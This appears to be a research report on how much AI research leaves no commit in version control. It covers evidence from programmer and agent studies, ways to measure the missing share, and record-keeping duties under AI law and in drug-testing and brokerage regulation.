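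With a query interface, the code stays on the company's machines. Uber's GitFarm is a central service that takes a list of git commands from a program, checks the program's permissions, runs the commands in a temporary sandbox and returns the output. One Uber program uses GitFarm to help find commits that skipped code review, and handles 10,000 to 20,000 events an hour across about 9,000 repositories. Uber built the service for its own software, but a company could give inspectors an account on something similar. They might ask for every abandoned change to the grading code in March, with its author and the reviewers' comments. The company would still decide which records the service could reach. It would also see every query, so it could work out what the inspectors suspected.

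Under supervised access, the inspector works on a company machine with an employee present and uses the company's own search and review tools. Nobody has to convert anything, and the inspector can move from a review to the snapshots behind it and then to the build logs. At Google this would probably be the quickest way to understand the snapshots. The company would decide when the inspector visits and what they can take away, and would set up their account. On a system like Piper, which has permissions for individual files, an ordinary employee's account might not have access to the most sensitive training code, so the inspector would need to see the permission lists as well as the code.

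## How large a share of research changes leaves no commit

No published study appears to have measured the share of research changes that leave no commit inside a leading AI company. The nearest evidence comes from Java programmers in 2012, open-source developers who work with AI coding agents, and one AI agent that spent ten weeks redesigning an image classifier. Between about a third and 70% of changes left no commit in these cases, but each study counted something different. For the ten-week agent, the share is 68% on one reasonable measure and zero on another.

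### Three ways to weigh a change

To work out the missing share, list the changes, give each one a weight, and divide:

missing share = total weight of the changes without a commit ÷ total weight of all the changes

Subtracting the result from 1 gives the share of changes that the commit history covers. Ideally the list would include only consequential changes, but none of the studies below could separate those out.

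The simplest method gives every change a weight of 1, so the share is a fraction of the number of changes. Changes can also be weighted by the GPU-hours used to test them (a GPU-hour is one training chip running for one hour) or by their effect on results, such as the accuracy they added.

Suppose a team tries ten changes in a month. Seven fail after tests of 10 GPU-hours each and leave no commit. The team commits the other three, whose tests took 10, 10 and 910 GPU-hours. The uncommitted changes account for 70% of the changes tried, 7% of the computing power (70 of 1,000 GPU-hours) and none of the accuracy gained, since only the committed changes helped. If the 910 GPU-hour test had been for one of the seven failures instead, the uncommitted changes would account for 97% of the computing power.

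In two real clusters, less than 4% of jobs used most of the GPU time. *SAKURAONE* (Konishi, Tsubouchi and Tsuruta, 2026) reports on a Japanese project that adapted language models to medicine on a cluster of 800 H100 chips. Single-machine jobs made up 76.9% of the total but took 1.8% of the GPU time, while jobs on 17 or more machines made up 3.3% and took 73.3%. *Characterization of Large Language Model Development in the Datacenter* (2024) reports an even more uneven split in one of Shanghai AI Laboratory's clusters in 2023. Evaluations were 92.9% of the jobs and used 0.8% of the GPU time, while pretraining, the long first stage of training, was 3.2% of the jobs and used 94.0%.

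Weighting by computing power therefore comes close to measuring only whether a few very large runs used committed code. That is useful to know, but Barnett found that many influential innovations needed little computing, which is a good reason to use other measures too.

Weighting changes by the accuracy they add gives a failed experiment a weight of zero, however much the team learned from it. Weighting them by their effect on later decisions would be closer to the definition of a consequential change, but nobody has a reliable way to measure that effect.

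### What programmers overwrite before they commit

For *Is It Dangerous to Use Version Control Histories to Study Source Code Evolution?* (2012), Negara, Vakilian and colleagues recorded every edit that 24 Java developers made in 1,652 hours of ordinary work. Thirteen were students and interns in research labs at the University of Illinois, and eleven worked on open-source projects in fields such as banking and marketing. The recording tool was an add-on to the developers' code editor and could detect only commits made from inside it, so the results about commits come from the 15 people who ran their version control there.

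The researchers counted changes to the program's syntax tree so that the count would not depend on how people type. A compiler builds this tree from code, with a node for each name, number, expression and statement. Adding, deleting or updating one node counts as one change. If a developer changes a constant from 5 to 4.9, then to 4.89, and commits, the node has been updated twice, and the second update shadows the first. If a developer adds a node and deletes it again before committing, every operation on it counts as shadowed.

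On this measure, 37% of changes were shadowed. Negara and colleagues then excluded the shadowed changes that only undid an earlier edit, or that commented code out and back in. The remaining 78% of shadowed changes were authentic edits, so about 29% of all changes (0.37 × 0.78) were authentic edits that no commit contains.

There are several reasons not to apply the 37% to AI research. The measure weights every node equally, so renaming a variable counts as much as changing a learning rate, and writing and then deleting one long function can add hundreds of shadowed changes. Nobody checked whether the developers ran their programs between edits, so many of the shadowed edits may have been drafts that were never run. By contrast, the researcher in the first section's example tried three learning rates between two commits, and the two shadowed edits were both experiments with results.

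Other features of the study lower the figure. It covers only edits between two commits of the same file, so it misses scratch files that were never committed and settings typed at launch. The developers' habits may also differ from those of researchers today. The tool recorded commits to CVS and Subversion, older systems in which a commit goes straight to the shared server. That may have encouraged developers to wait until their code was presentable, whereas git users can commit privately and tidy up later.

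No one seems to have repeated the study. The closest modern equivalent is *SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026), which collected almost 18,000 sessions in which open-source developers worked with AI coding agents. The developers had installed a tool that publishes their session transcripts and links them to commits. The researchers replayed the agent's edits in sequence, so they could check whether each line it wrote reached a commit.

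About 59.4% of the lines appeared in a commit, so the other 40.6% were missing. The developer deleted most of the missing lines before committing. Some of those could have survived in a rewritten form, so the researchers checked 100 of the deletions by hand. In 92 of them, nothing similar appeared in the commit.

The true loss is probably higher, because the tool publishes nothing when a developer abandons an agent's work entirely. The figure also changed as the dataset grew. In April 2026, 44.3% of the agents' lines reached a commit across 205 repositories. By September, the dataset covered 707 repositories and the share had risen by 15 percentage points. Most of these projects are applications and programming tools, where a deleted line is more likely to be a clumsy first attempt than a failed experiment.

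*On the Prospects of Dynamic LLM Conversations in Software Development* (2026) counts whole conversations instead of lines. Developers in three groups committed some of the generated code after 46%, 52% and 68% of their conversations with an AI assistant. So 32% to 54% of conversations, depending on the group, added no generated code to the repository, although the developers may still have learned something from them.

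### One agent's ten weeks of research

The most useful single case is a real AI research project with a complete list of what the researcher tried. *Long-Horizon Autonomous Architecture Research with a Language-Model Agent* (Safdar and Saadeldin, University College Dublin, August 2026) describes giving a general-purpose language model a research problem and about ten weeks on a shared cluster, where it used about 2,400 GPU-hours. The agent had to improve a vision transformer, a type of network that classifies images, without the usual mechanism for comparing different parts of an image. People wrote the brief, added tools and harder datasets along the way, and fixed problems, but the agent chose every experiment.

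Each experiment tested one change, which the researchers call a hypothesis. If the change beat the best accuracy so far, the agent committed it and built on it. If not, the agent restored the old files. Counting the rows in the published record gives these totals:

| Phase | Dataset | Numbered | In the record | Committed | No commit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | CIFAR-10 (small images, 10 classes) | 42 | 42 | 15 (36%) | 27 |
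| 1b | CIFAR-10, with access to research papers | 25 | 21 | 8 (38%) | 13 |
| 2 | CIFAR-100 (small images, 100 classes) | 32 | 31 | 10 (32%) | 21 |
| 3 | ImageNet-1K (larger images, 1,000 classes) | 18 | 17 | 2 (12%) | 15 |
| Total | | 117 | 111 | 35 (32%) | 76 (68%) |

The second phase, 1b, has 25 hypothesis numbers but only 21 entries, and the last two phases are each missing one entry. Safdar and Saadeldin don't explain these six gaps. If those six also left no commit, 82 of the agent's 117 hypotheses, or 70%, are missing from the commit history. Either way, the share is roughly seven in ten.

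Only 2 of the 42 hypotheses in the first phase changed code. The other 40 changed configuration values, such as the learning rate or the number of layers. The agent committed these too when they worked, and they make up 20 of the 35 commits in the whole project. If the agent had typed these values on the command line instead, the research and its results would have been the same, but only the 15 successful code changes would have left a commit, and the missing share would have been 86%.

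Measured by accuracy gained, the missing share is zero because the agent was instructed to commit every improvement. This measure can also show high coverage even if an inspector finds few commits. The agent's first hypothesis added 21.41 of the 26.92 percentage points it gained on CIFAR-10, so an inspector who found only that commit would have about 80% coverage of the gains on that dataset.

The record lists one phase 2 hypothesis as discarded even though it raised accuracy by 2.77 points, more than all ten of that phase's commits combined. The change may have exceeded the limit on the model's size, or the entry may be a mistake. If the entry is correct, 58% of the gains in that phase were never committed. A gain of 0.01 points in phase 1b also went uncommitted.

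The share of computing power spent on changes that left no commit can't be calculated, because the record does not give GPU-hours for each hypothesis. Long validation runs of designs the agent had already committed used much of the total computing power, which would lower the share. But the agent discarded 15 of its 17 experiments on ImageNet, the most demanding dataset, which would raise it.

The agent also recorded its failures in a research log. Before each experiment, it wrote down its reasons, any papers it was drawing on, the exact change and the expected cost. Afterwards, it added the result and whether it had kept the change. An inspector could reconstruct the rejected designs from this log but would find only the 35 successes in the repository.

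### The argument for a large gap

The case that most consequential research leaves no commit has four premises:

1. Most changes that researchers try don't improve the result.
2. People and agents usually don't commit a change that failed, or don't keep the commit.
3. Failures often affect what a team does next, so many of them are consequential.
4. Some successful changes leave no commit either, because they consist of launch settings, data or prompts outside the repository.

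There is good evidence that most attempts by agents fail. The Dublin agent failed about two times in three, and the autoresearch run described earlier kept 29 of 276 changes. Experienced people who think harder before each experiment might do better, but nobody has published their success rate at a leading company.

Whether failures leave a commit depends on how a team works. *An Auditable AI Agent Loop for Empirical Economics* (2026) has an agent remove the commits of failed experiments, as autoresearch does. An idea can fail in such a loop just because its run takes too long. The economics loop treats any run longer than 30 minutes as a crash, and the medical version of autoresearch in *From Clinical Intent to Clinical Model* reverts any change whose run exceeds its time budget by more than ten minutes.

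By contrast, the append-only branch that Cadet and colleagues used left out no attempts. Even a crashed attempt got a commit containing the training script, the list of model inputs and the scores, so anyone could rerun it from the git history alone. The same set of experiments can therefore have a missing share of nearly 90% or zero, depending on a line or two in the agent's instructions. Keeping a separate log doesn't guarantee a complete record either, since 43 of Wong's 50 trials went unlogged.

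The premise about consequential failures is the hardest to assess. If all 35 of the Dublin agent's commits were consequential, more than 35 of its 76 failures (46%) would also have to be consequential for most consequential changes to be missing from the commit history. That is a large share, and some of the failures were close to repeats. Near the end, the agent tried five narrow variations on its best design in a row and all five failed. It is doubtful that the agent learned something from each one.

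Some of the 35 commits were probably not consequential either. Nine raised accuracy by 0.05 points or less, which could easily be chance, and the researchers did not repeat every successful experiment to check. Without those nine, only 27 of the 76 failures would have to be consequential for most consequential changes to have left no commit. At the autoresearch run's success rate, only about 12% of the failures would have to be.

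Some evidence suggests that failures matter. The Dublin agent had to read its log at the start of each session, and its decisions got worse when the researchers tried dropping the log's fixed format to save tokens. *An AI Scientist that Doesn't Drift* (2026) presents a system that carries failed explanations and unresolved hypotheses from one batch of experiments to the next, because the score alone does not show which directions to abandon. Neither case shows what fraction of failures influenced a later choice.

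Changes outside the repository are common even in organisations that use git for all their code. *Project smells* (2022) examined eight machine-learning projects at the bank ING. All eight kept their code in git, but none used DVC, a tool for versioning datasets. Three had committed some large files, including training data. Some projects received their data only when the program ran, so a change to that data could alter a model without a commit.

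Teams that keep only what works quite likely try many more changes than they commit. The argument doesn't show this for every team, and it depends on counting a failed idea the same as a successful one.

### The argument for a small gap

Someone who thinks the gap is small can accept nearly all of this and still object that changes without commits are the wrong thing to count. On this view, a research idea affects the world when it goes into a model that people use. Training such a model requires shared code (see the section on notebooks), so any good idea will eventually reach the repository.

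The accuracy-weighted figures fit this view well, and the cluster figures partly fit it. If 3.3% of jobs use 73.3% of the GPU time, a company has good reason to take particular care over the code for those jobs. A missing record of a two-minute test on one chip seems minor in comparison.

This argument is strong for an inspector who wants to know what is in a finished model, but much weaker for one who wants to know what research took place and who did it. The engineer who commits a discovery may have had no part in finding it. The argument also assumes that everything important about a training run is code, and that research matters only when it adds something to a model.

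Negative results show the difference most clearly. In most transformers, splitting the attention mechanism into several "heads" that work in parallel improves the model. The Dublin agent tried this twice in its unusual design, and accuracy fell by 1.13 points the first time and 0.36 the second. It concluded that a single head works better in this kind of network. Safdar and Saadeldin call this the most instructive of the agent's rediscoveries, and both experiments behind it are among the 76 that left no commit.

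The code used a single head from the start and still does in its final version, so someone reading it could not tell whether this was a tested conclusion or a default that nobody had questioned. Although the final code matches the conclusion, this case fits the argument for a large gap better than the argument for a small one.

The share of launch settings missing from the repository depends on a team's habits. If engineers commit a configuration file for every important run, the repository contains the values that shaped the released model, and the missing share for large runs may be close to zero. If they override those files at launch, the repository has all the code but the wrong settings. This especially affects the share measured by computing power, because one override in the largest run of the year could make most of the year's GPU-hours count as missing. Company policy can get launch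 settings committed more easily than failed ideas, because there are few large runs and people already watch them closely.

The argument that everything important ends up in shared code is weakest for one-off analyses, as the earlier example of the leaked test questions showed. These analyses account for very little computing power and may not use the cluster at all. Most of them probably change nothing, and the notebook studies covered earlier suggest that much exploratory code is trivial. But the few that do change a decision get no later chance to enter the repository, unlike a good idea for a training method.

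### How a company could measure the share

A company, or an evaluator working inside one, could get a reasonable estimate of this share by sampling runs from the cluster's job log and trying to match each one to a commit. The log is useful because it doesn't depend on researchers keeping records. *Characterization of Large Language Model Development in the Datacenter* reports that the Shanghai laboratory's log included each job's times, machines, final status and the folder it ran in. The laboratory has published these traces, but outsiders can't match them to commits without the code.

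A simple random sample would include too few large jobs. In the Japanese cluster, jobs that used 17 or more machines took most of the computing power, but a random sample of 500 jobs would include only about 16 of them. It would be better to sample each size of job separately and then combine the results. Checking about 400 jobs of each size would give a margin of error of around 5 percentage points for that size. If there were fewer than 400 large jobs, the evaluator could check them all.

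The table below uses the proportions that Konishi and colleagues reported. The last column is invented to show the calculation.

| Size of job | Share of jobs | Share of GPU time | Runs with no matching commit (invented) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 machine | 76.9% | 1.8% | 70% |
| 2 to 16 machines | 19.8% | 24.9% | 40% |
| 17 or more machines | 3.3% | 73.3% | 10% |

Weighting the last column by share of jobs and adding up gives a missing share of 62%. Weighting it by share of GPU time gives 19%. The same cluster can look badly documented or quite well documented depending on which number a company publishes, so it should publish both.

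For each run in the sample, the evaluator would look for a commit that is still in the shared repository and matches the code that ran. A run should count as fully matched only if there were no uncommitted changes and all its settings and data versions were in tracked files. Many runs will match only partly, for example because the code was committed but someone typed the learning rate at launch. Reporting partial matches separately would show how much of the unrecorded work is launch settings and how much is code.

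Timing can cause false matches because a researcher may edit the code while her job waits in the queue, a problem *MLXP* also describes. The evaluator should therefore use the job's start time, not its submission time. A job's final status is also a poor guide to whether an idea failed. In the Japanese project, jobs that users cancelled took 73.5% of the GPU time, but people often set a generous training limit and cancelled the run once the model stopped improving.

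The evaluator should do the matching soon after the runs. *A Guide to Computational Reproducibility in Signal Processing and Machine Learning* (2021) describes researchers who needed weeks to find which version of their own code had produced their plots, partly because some experiments took five days to rerun. Drawing a small sample every week and asking each researcher about it within a few days would avoid much of this. But staff who know about the study may start to commit more carefully. Comparing the first few weeks with a sample of older runs would give some idea of how large that effect is.

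The next step is to ask what was different about each run, because the number of runs is not the number of changes. Fifty evaluations of the same model may involve no change, and twenty runs with different random seeds may test only one. The researcher should be able to say what a run was testing, or the transcript should show it if an agent did the work. The evaluator could also note whether a person or an agent had the idea, and compare the share of changes that left no commit in each group.

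To estimate what share of *consequential* changes leaves no commit, two people who know the project could independently judge whether each change affected a later model or decision, without being told whether it had a commit. They should judge the changes some months later, when the effects are clearer, and the study should report how often they agreed. If they seldom agree, the company cannot yet measure this share.

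Even a careful version of this study would miss work that never goes through the scheduler, such as an analysis on a laptop or a prompt that someone edits in a database, and it would undercount experiments in interactive sessions. To find some of this work, the evaluator could also sample decisions. They could pick 50 occasions when a team adopted or dropped a method, ask what evidence persuaded the team, and look for the code behind it. If the evidence was a chart in a chat message and nobody can find the notebook that produced it, the evaluator has found a missing change that a search of the job log would not have turned up.

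## Record-keeping duties in AI law and in other regulated fields

Researchers and agents leave much of their work unrecorded out of habit, so a law could in principle require them to record more. Drug-safety laboratories and stockbrokers have been subject to such laws for decades, and AI developers recently became subject to a few. But the AI laws mostly concern documents about finished models and their risks, and none of the AI laws covered here requires a company to record each experiment.

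A record-keeping law can impose four separate duties: to create a record, to keep it for a set time, to protect it from alteration, and to hand it over on request. Suppose an AI agent runs 40 experiments in March, in a sandbox that the company deletes the same night, and an inspector asks about them in September. If the company only has to hand over what it holds, it can truthfully reply that it holds nothing. A duty to keep records would have saved any existing transcript, but the company could have switched logging off so that none was created. If it had to create and keep a transcript but was free to edit it, it might have removed the most interesting experiment. Even a complete transcript would not help an inspector who had no right to see it. A "retention rule" here means a rule that imposes all four duties.

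### The EU AI Act and its code of practice

The EU AI Act sets separate record-keeping duties for AI systems in sensitive uses and for general-purpose models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude.

The Act classes some sensitive uses as high-risk, including software that sorts job applications. Article 12 requires such a system to log events automatically while it operates. Article 19 requires the provider to keep the logs it controls for at least six months, and Article 18 requires it to keep the technical documentation for ten years after the system goes on the market. The logs might show how a hiring tool handled an application, but they would not cover the experiments that led to the tool.

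These duties have not started yet. An amending regulation postponed them. It came into force on 27 July 2026, according to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules*. Danish Standards' *Digital Omnibus for AI approved* gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and 2 August 2028 for systems built into other products.

The duties for general-purpose models began in August 2025 and are closer to research. Article 53 requires the provider to document how it trained and tested the model, keep the document up to date, and give it on request to the AI Office, the EU's regulator for these models. An annex to the Act lists the contents, including the main design choices and the reasons for them. Suppose a team tried five ways of penalising long answers and adopted one. The documentation should cover the one it adopted, and the reasons might mention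 the other four. The annex does not require the code or scores for those four, so someone could write the whole document after the research was over.

A voluntary code of practice published by the European Commission in July 2025 goes further. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed it, and Meta declined. Signatories agree to keep each version of the documentation for ten years after the model's release and to protect it from "unintended alterations", though deliberate changes would concern an inspector more. For the most capable models, they also agree to keep records of evaluations, safety measures and the key decisions in managing risk. Some of that work takes place while a model is still in training, so the code covers part of the period before release.

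The Act mostly doesn't cover that period. Article 2 exempts research, testing and development on a model before it goes on the market or into service, as well as models that exist solely for scientific research. Once a company releases a model, it can't use the exemption to leave the training process out of the documentation. But the Act generally requires no record of ideas the company drops or models it trains and never uses.

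### California, New York and Illinois

California, New York and Illinois have passed similar laws for developers of frontier models, which the laws define as general-purpose models trained with more than 10^26 operations. The heaviest duties apply to developers with annual revenue above $500 million. The table draws on the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) and AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), which reproduces the Californian law.

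| | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027 for registration; 1 January 2028 for safety frameworks and audits |
| Documents a large developer must create | A safety framework, a report on each released model, and summaries of its assessments of risk from internal use | The same | The same, and a yearly audit report by an outside firm |
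| What it must keep | The full text behind anything it blacked out in a published document, for 5 years | The same | The same, and the audit report for as long as a frontier model is deployed plus 5 years |
| What outsiders can see | The published documents; a state office also receives the risk summaries | The same | The same; the auditor can also see all materials "reasonably necessary" for the audit |

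The five-year duty covers only what a company redacts from its published safety framework. If it removes a paragraph to protect a trade secret, it must keep that paragraph, but not the records of the experiments behind it. The closest thing to a rule against altering records is a ban on materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. That ban would cover a falsified report, but probably not a notebook that a researcher had tidied.

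All three laws apply to unreleased models in one respect. A company becomes a frontier developer when it starts a large enough training run, whether or not it releases the model, and its framework must cover the risks of using its own models internally. By default, a large developer sends the state a summary of any assessment of those risks every three months. A summary might mention that AI agents do much of the company's research, but it would not contain the agents' transcripts, which the laws do not require the company to keep.

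New York came close to a stricter rule. An earlier State Senate print of the bill would have made large developers record the specific tests and results used in any assessment of a frontier model, in enough detail for outsiders to repeat the procedure. Developers would have had to keep these records for as long as the model was deployed plus five years. In effect, this would have required a run record for every safety test, including the launch settings that mattered so much in the evaluation incidents described earlier. The rule would have created records that otherwise might not exist, but it did not cover ordinary training experiments, and it left a loophole by requiring developers to record only "as and when reasonably possible".

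That duty is not in the final law. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), an alert from the law firm Wiley, reports that the governor signed the final version on March 27, 2026. It repealed the text passed in 2025 and brought the law closer to California's. Public.Law's *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1421*, a copy of the section checked in October 2026, contains only the five-year duty to keep redacted text. Even that duty may be hard to enforce, because the fines of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones cover failing to publish, send or report something, making false statements, or breaking the company's own framework, but not failing to keep a document. The earlier print set fines of up to $10 million and $30 million for any violation of the section that contained its record-keeping duties.

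That print also required a yearly outside audit. New York's final law does not, but a bill introduced in May (New York State Senate, 2026) would add third-party verification. Illinois is so far the only state to require an independent audit of large frontier developers, according to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026).

The Illinois auditor has a broad right of access, but the developer may insist that the auditor read materials on its premises and may restrict copying and note-taking. The audit also covers the developer's compliance with the act, not what research it did. An auditor checking a claim about a safety test could reasonably ask for the run's settings and logs. If the developer had already deleted them, the auditor could report this as a weakness in internal controls, which might lead the developer to keep more the following year.

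The Illinois retention period also depends on deployment, which the act defines as making a model available to a third party, with an exception for research, development and evaluation. A company that used its best model only internally would never deploy it under this definition. The act does not make clear how long the company would have to keep an audit report that covered only that model.

### Records in a draft international agreement

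An agreement that restricted research would need better evidence than these laws provide. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) drafts one for a coalition led by the United States and China. The agreement would ban training runs above 10^24 operations and require approval and monitoring for runs between 10^22 and 10^24. Inspectors could examine the training data for these smaller runs, with safeguards against leaks.

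The draft sets strict record-keeping rules for chips. Within 120 days, each country would submit a register of every cluster more powerful than 16 H100s, listing the location, type, number and, where available, serial numbers of the chips. It would update the register at least every 90 days and announce any chip transfer 14 days ahead. Inspectors could require chain-of-custody records for each move, and a destroyed chip would need a certificate.

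The overview of the agreement lists legal prohibitions, interviews and whistleblowers as ways to check the restrictions on research. Scher's later catalogue of mechanisms, covered in the first section, includes auditable records of research activity. The emphasis on chips makes sense because inspectors can count chips and may still find one that is missing from the register, but they can't count experiments that left no record.

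The records of monitored training runs would also miss a lot of research. Scher estimates that about half of Barnett's 36 innovations took around 10^21 operations or less, a tenth of the level at which monitoring of training starts. Anyone testing such an idea on a large cluster would still be using monitored chips. But a group with 16 H100s, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, could test it outside any declared facility. Scher and colleagues estimate that those chips would take about a week to reach 10^22 operations.

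### Raw data in drug-safety laboratories

In the 1970s, US regulators discovered that some laboratories testing drugs and chemicals on animals had kept poor records or invented results. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) responded with its good laboratory practice rules in 1978. At Industrial Bio-Test, one of the largest testing laboratories, regulators eventually judged most of the studies they audited to be invalid, and a jury convicted three former officials of fraud in 1983.

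The rules define raw data as worksheets, records, memoranda and notes, or exact copies of them, that result from original observations and activities in a study and are "necessary for the reconstruction and evaluation of the report of that study". Raw data can include computer printouts and data recorded by automated instruments.

The researcher whose notebook showed 8,100 documents instead of 9,000 reported that dropping the longest tenth improved a model's score. Her raw data would include the original notebook with the figure of 8,100, the documents the model was trained on, and the scores. Without them, nobody could find out that she had dropped 19% of the documents. If she re-ran the notebook from top to bottom and got 9,000, the new file would not be an exact copy, so it could not replace the original. A cell that only displayed the first few documents would probably fall outside the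 definition of raw data, because nobody needs it to evaluate her report.

A training log is a simpler case. A program records the error at each step, much as a laboratory instrument records a temperature, and a reader needs those figures to check a claim about the run. The run's settings belong with the figures, wherever the researcher typed the settings.

The rules also forbid changes that obscure the original entry, and they require the laboratory to record the reason for each change, the date and the person responsible. Shadowed changes would break these rules if the overwritten version had produced a result in the study. The autoresearch loop, which replaces `run.log` with each new experiment, would also break them.

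Laboratories must also keep the raw data from studies that never lead to an application to the FDA, for at least two years after the study is completed or abandoned. Each laboratory maintains a master schedule of its studies, so an inspector can pick one that has no final report and ask to see the data. Someone looking for discarded AI experiments would want to do the same. The FDA can refuse to consider a study if the laboratory will not allow an inspection.

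The system still depends on laboratories following the rules. In September 2024, more than 45 years after issuing the rules, the FDA sent warning letters to two testing laboratories in China over lapses that cast doubt on their data.

The comparison with AI research is limited by what the rules count as a study. They apply to safety studies with a written protocol approved in advance, and they explicitly exclude basic exploratory work to find out whether a substance might be useful, such as a chemist trying 40 compounds to see if any has an effect. Most AI research that never gets committed is more like this exploratory work, though a safety evaluation of a finished model would fit the definition of a study much better. Drug companies also have a strong reason to keep good data, because they cannot sell a drug until the FDA accepts the evidence for it. AI companies generally need no such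 approval for the results of their experiments.

### Messages that brokers failed to keep

Rule 17a-4 of the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) requires brokers to keep their business communications for at least three years, the first two in an easily accessible place. They must store electronic records either in a form that nobody can rewrite or erase, or with an audit trail that lets someone recreate the original. They must also produce the records promptly when the SEC asks. The rule covers all four duties, though the first, creating the record, takes little effort because sending a message creates it.

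Many firms broke the rule anyway, because staff used channels their employers did not record. In December 2021 the brokerage arm of JPMorgan agreed to pay $125 million and admitted that employees had discussed business by text message, WhatsApp and personal email for years. These employees included senior supervisors responsible for enforcing the bank's policy against this. The SEC said the missing messages had affected several of its investigations. In September 2022 it announced combined penalties of more than $1.1 billion against 16 firms.

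By the SEC's count, the campaign had led to charges against more than 100 firms and more than $2 billion in penalties by the end of the agency's 2024 fiscal year. That year alone accounted for more than 70 of the firms and more than $600 million of the penalties. One firm, Qatalyst Partners, reported itself, cooperated and paid no penalty.

These totals show that people at firms with large compliance departments used whatever was most convenient, despite a clear and long-standing duty to keep records. An AI researcher who finds the company's recorded notebook service slow could similarly switch to a laptop and a personal cloud account. The totals don't show what share of messages went unrecorded or whether the penalties reduced it. The number of firms charged depends on how hard the SEC looked as well as on how many broke the rule.

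A missing message is easier to discover than an experiment lost with a deleted sandbox, because the message had a recipient, who may still have a copy and may work for another firm that the SEC is investigating. But an AI company controls the cluster on which its larger experiments have to run and can log every job there, while a bank has little control over its employees' phones. The AI company has similarly little control over small analyses on a laptop.

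### The order to preserve ChatGPT conversations

On May 13, 2025, Magistrate Judge Ona Wang ordered OpenAI to preserve, until further notice, all the output logs that it would otherwise have deleted. The order concerned users' conversations, not research. The *New York Times* and other news organisations were suing the company for copyright infringement and wanted evidence of ChatGPT reproducing their articles. Before the order, OpenAI normally deleted a conversation within 30 days of a user deleting it.

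The order covered the free, Plus, Pro and Team versions of ChatGPT, as well as most use of OpenAI's models by other companies' software. It did not cover the Enterprise and Edu versions, or business customers whose contracts said that OpenAI would not store their data. OpenAI had nothing to preserve for those business customers, and the court did not require it to start making records.

The news organisations argued that OpenAI was destroying evidence. They said people who used ChatGPT to get around a paywall might be especially likely to delete the conversation afterwards, so the surviving logs could be misleading. OpenAI called this speculation and objected that the order made it break its promises to hundreds of millions of people who had nothing to do with the lawsuit, many of whom had told ChatGPT about their health, money or relationships. It also said that changing its deletion systems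 would take a lot of engineering work and money. District Judge Sidney Stein rejected these objections in June.

OpenAI's duty to preserve new conversations ended on September 26, 2025, under an order that Judge Wang approved on October 9. OpenAI still had to keep the logs it had already saved and continue saving logs from accounts that the news organisations had identified. The parties then disputed access to the logs. In November, Judge Wang ordered OpenAI to hand over a sample of 20 million conversations with identifying details removed, and Judge Stein upheld the order in January 2026. The court treated keeping the logs and handing them over as separate matters, with separate safeguards.

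The case shows that a duty to keep records can take effect quickly if software already creates them. An AI company whose agents' transcripts expire after 30 days could likewise stop deleting them. But the order could not recover conversations that OpenAI had deleted before May, and a similar order for research could not recover sandboxes deleted last year.

The privacy objection is weaker for research records. Most of the people in them would be employees, whose work accounts many companies already monitor, and an AI agent's transcript may contain little about anyone. The objection still applies when researchers study users' conversations, because a record of the data would contain the same private material that OpenAI's users wanted deleted. Trade secrets are a bigger concern than in the ChatGPT case, since a research transcript may explain a valuable training method step by step. Storage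 could also cost more, because OpenAI had to keep text, while a full set of research records might include datasets of many terabytes and thousands of partly trained models.

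## Whether a retention rule could close the gap

None of the laws in the previous section makes an AI company record its experiments. A rule that did might have three parts:

1. Before any program starts on an AI chip that the company owns or rents, the company's software creates a run record.
2. The company links that record to the transcript of every AI agent that wrote the code, launched the run or read its results.
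3. The company stores records and transcripts unaltered for five years and gives them to an inspector on request.

An AI chip here means one built for data centres, such as the H100. The rule has no minimum size, so a two-minute test on one chip needs a record too. The argument that such a rule would close the gap has five premises:

1. A change has to run on the company's AI chips before it can be consequential.
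2. The company can record those runs without the researcher's cooperation.
3. The company can keep the records intact.
4. Inspectors can detect missing records.
5. Inspectors can interpret what they receive.

If all five were true, an inspector could find out about nearly every consequential change, including the failures. Each has exceptions. The most doubtful are that research has to run on the company's chips and that inspectors would notice a missing record.

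### Research that needs few chips

The simplest way round the rule is to do the early research somewhere else, so that the company's records begin only when the idea reaches its cluster. Eight H100s were enough for about half of the innovations that Barnett studied. By his estimate, all the experiments in the original transformer paper took 4 × 10^19 operations, which one H100 running at 40% of its full speed could do in about 28 hours. The machine used for the paper had a top speed of 85 trillion operations a second. A high-end gaming card can now roughly match that, so a researcher with an equally good idea could test it at home in about two weeks.

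However, small experiments may not show how good an idea is. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, measured how much computing various innovations save. An innovation with a gain of 10 lets a developer reach the same performance with a tenth of the computing. They removed components from a small transformer one at a time and found that most had a gain of less than 2. They also trained transformers and LSTMs, the design that transformers replaced, at a range of sizes. The transformer's gain over the LSTM was 7.9 at an easy performance target and 29 at a harder one.

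Gundlach and colleagues estimated a total gain of 3,360-fold since the LSTM, extrapolating to the computing budgets of 2023. The switch to transformers contributed a factor of 352, and a later correction to how developers divide computing between a larger model and more training data contributed a factor of 3.7. Because the gains multiply, their shares are measured on a logarithmic scale, where these two changes make up 88% of the total. Gundlach and colleagues conclude that the most valuable ideas can look modest in small tests, and that some might make small models worse. Testing whether such an idea works at large scale would take many chips, and under the retention rule those runs would leave records.

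The extrapolation is long because their transformers had at most 29 million parameters, and the result is sensitive to how well LSTMs would have scaled. A contributor to the LessWrong discussion *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities* also points out that the transformer and two other large advances came from experiments of about 10^19 operations. Small experiments are useful to a researcher if they can *predict* a large gain, even if they don't show one. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) suggests another explanation for the finding: researchers may have developed algorithms that suit large scales because they were scaling up at the time, and might have found different ones with less computing.

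These results are compatible if researchers find ideas on a few chips and confirm them on many. In that case the rule would catch most of the ideas a company ends up using, but perhaps months late and without the work that led to them. The gap may also shrink. If Barnett's trend continued to 2028, the median innovation would need the equivalent of about 1,000 H100s, which is more than anyone has at home.

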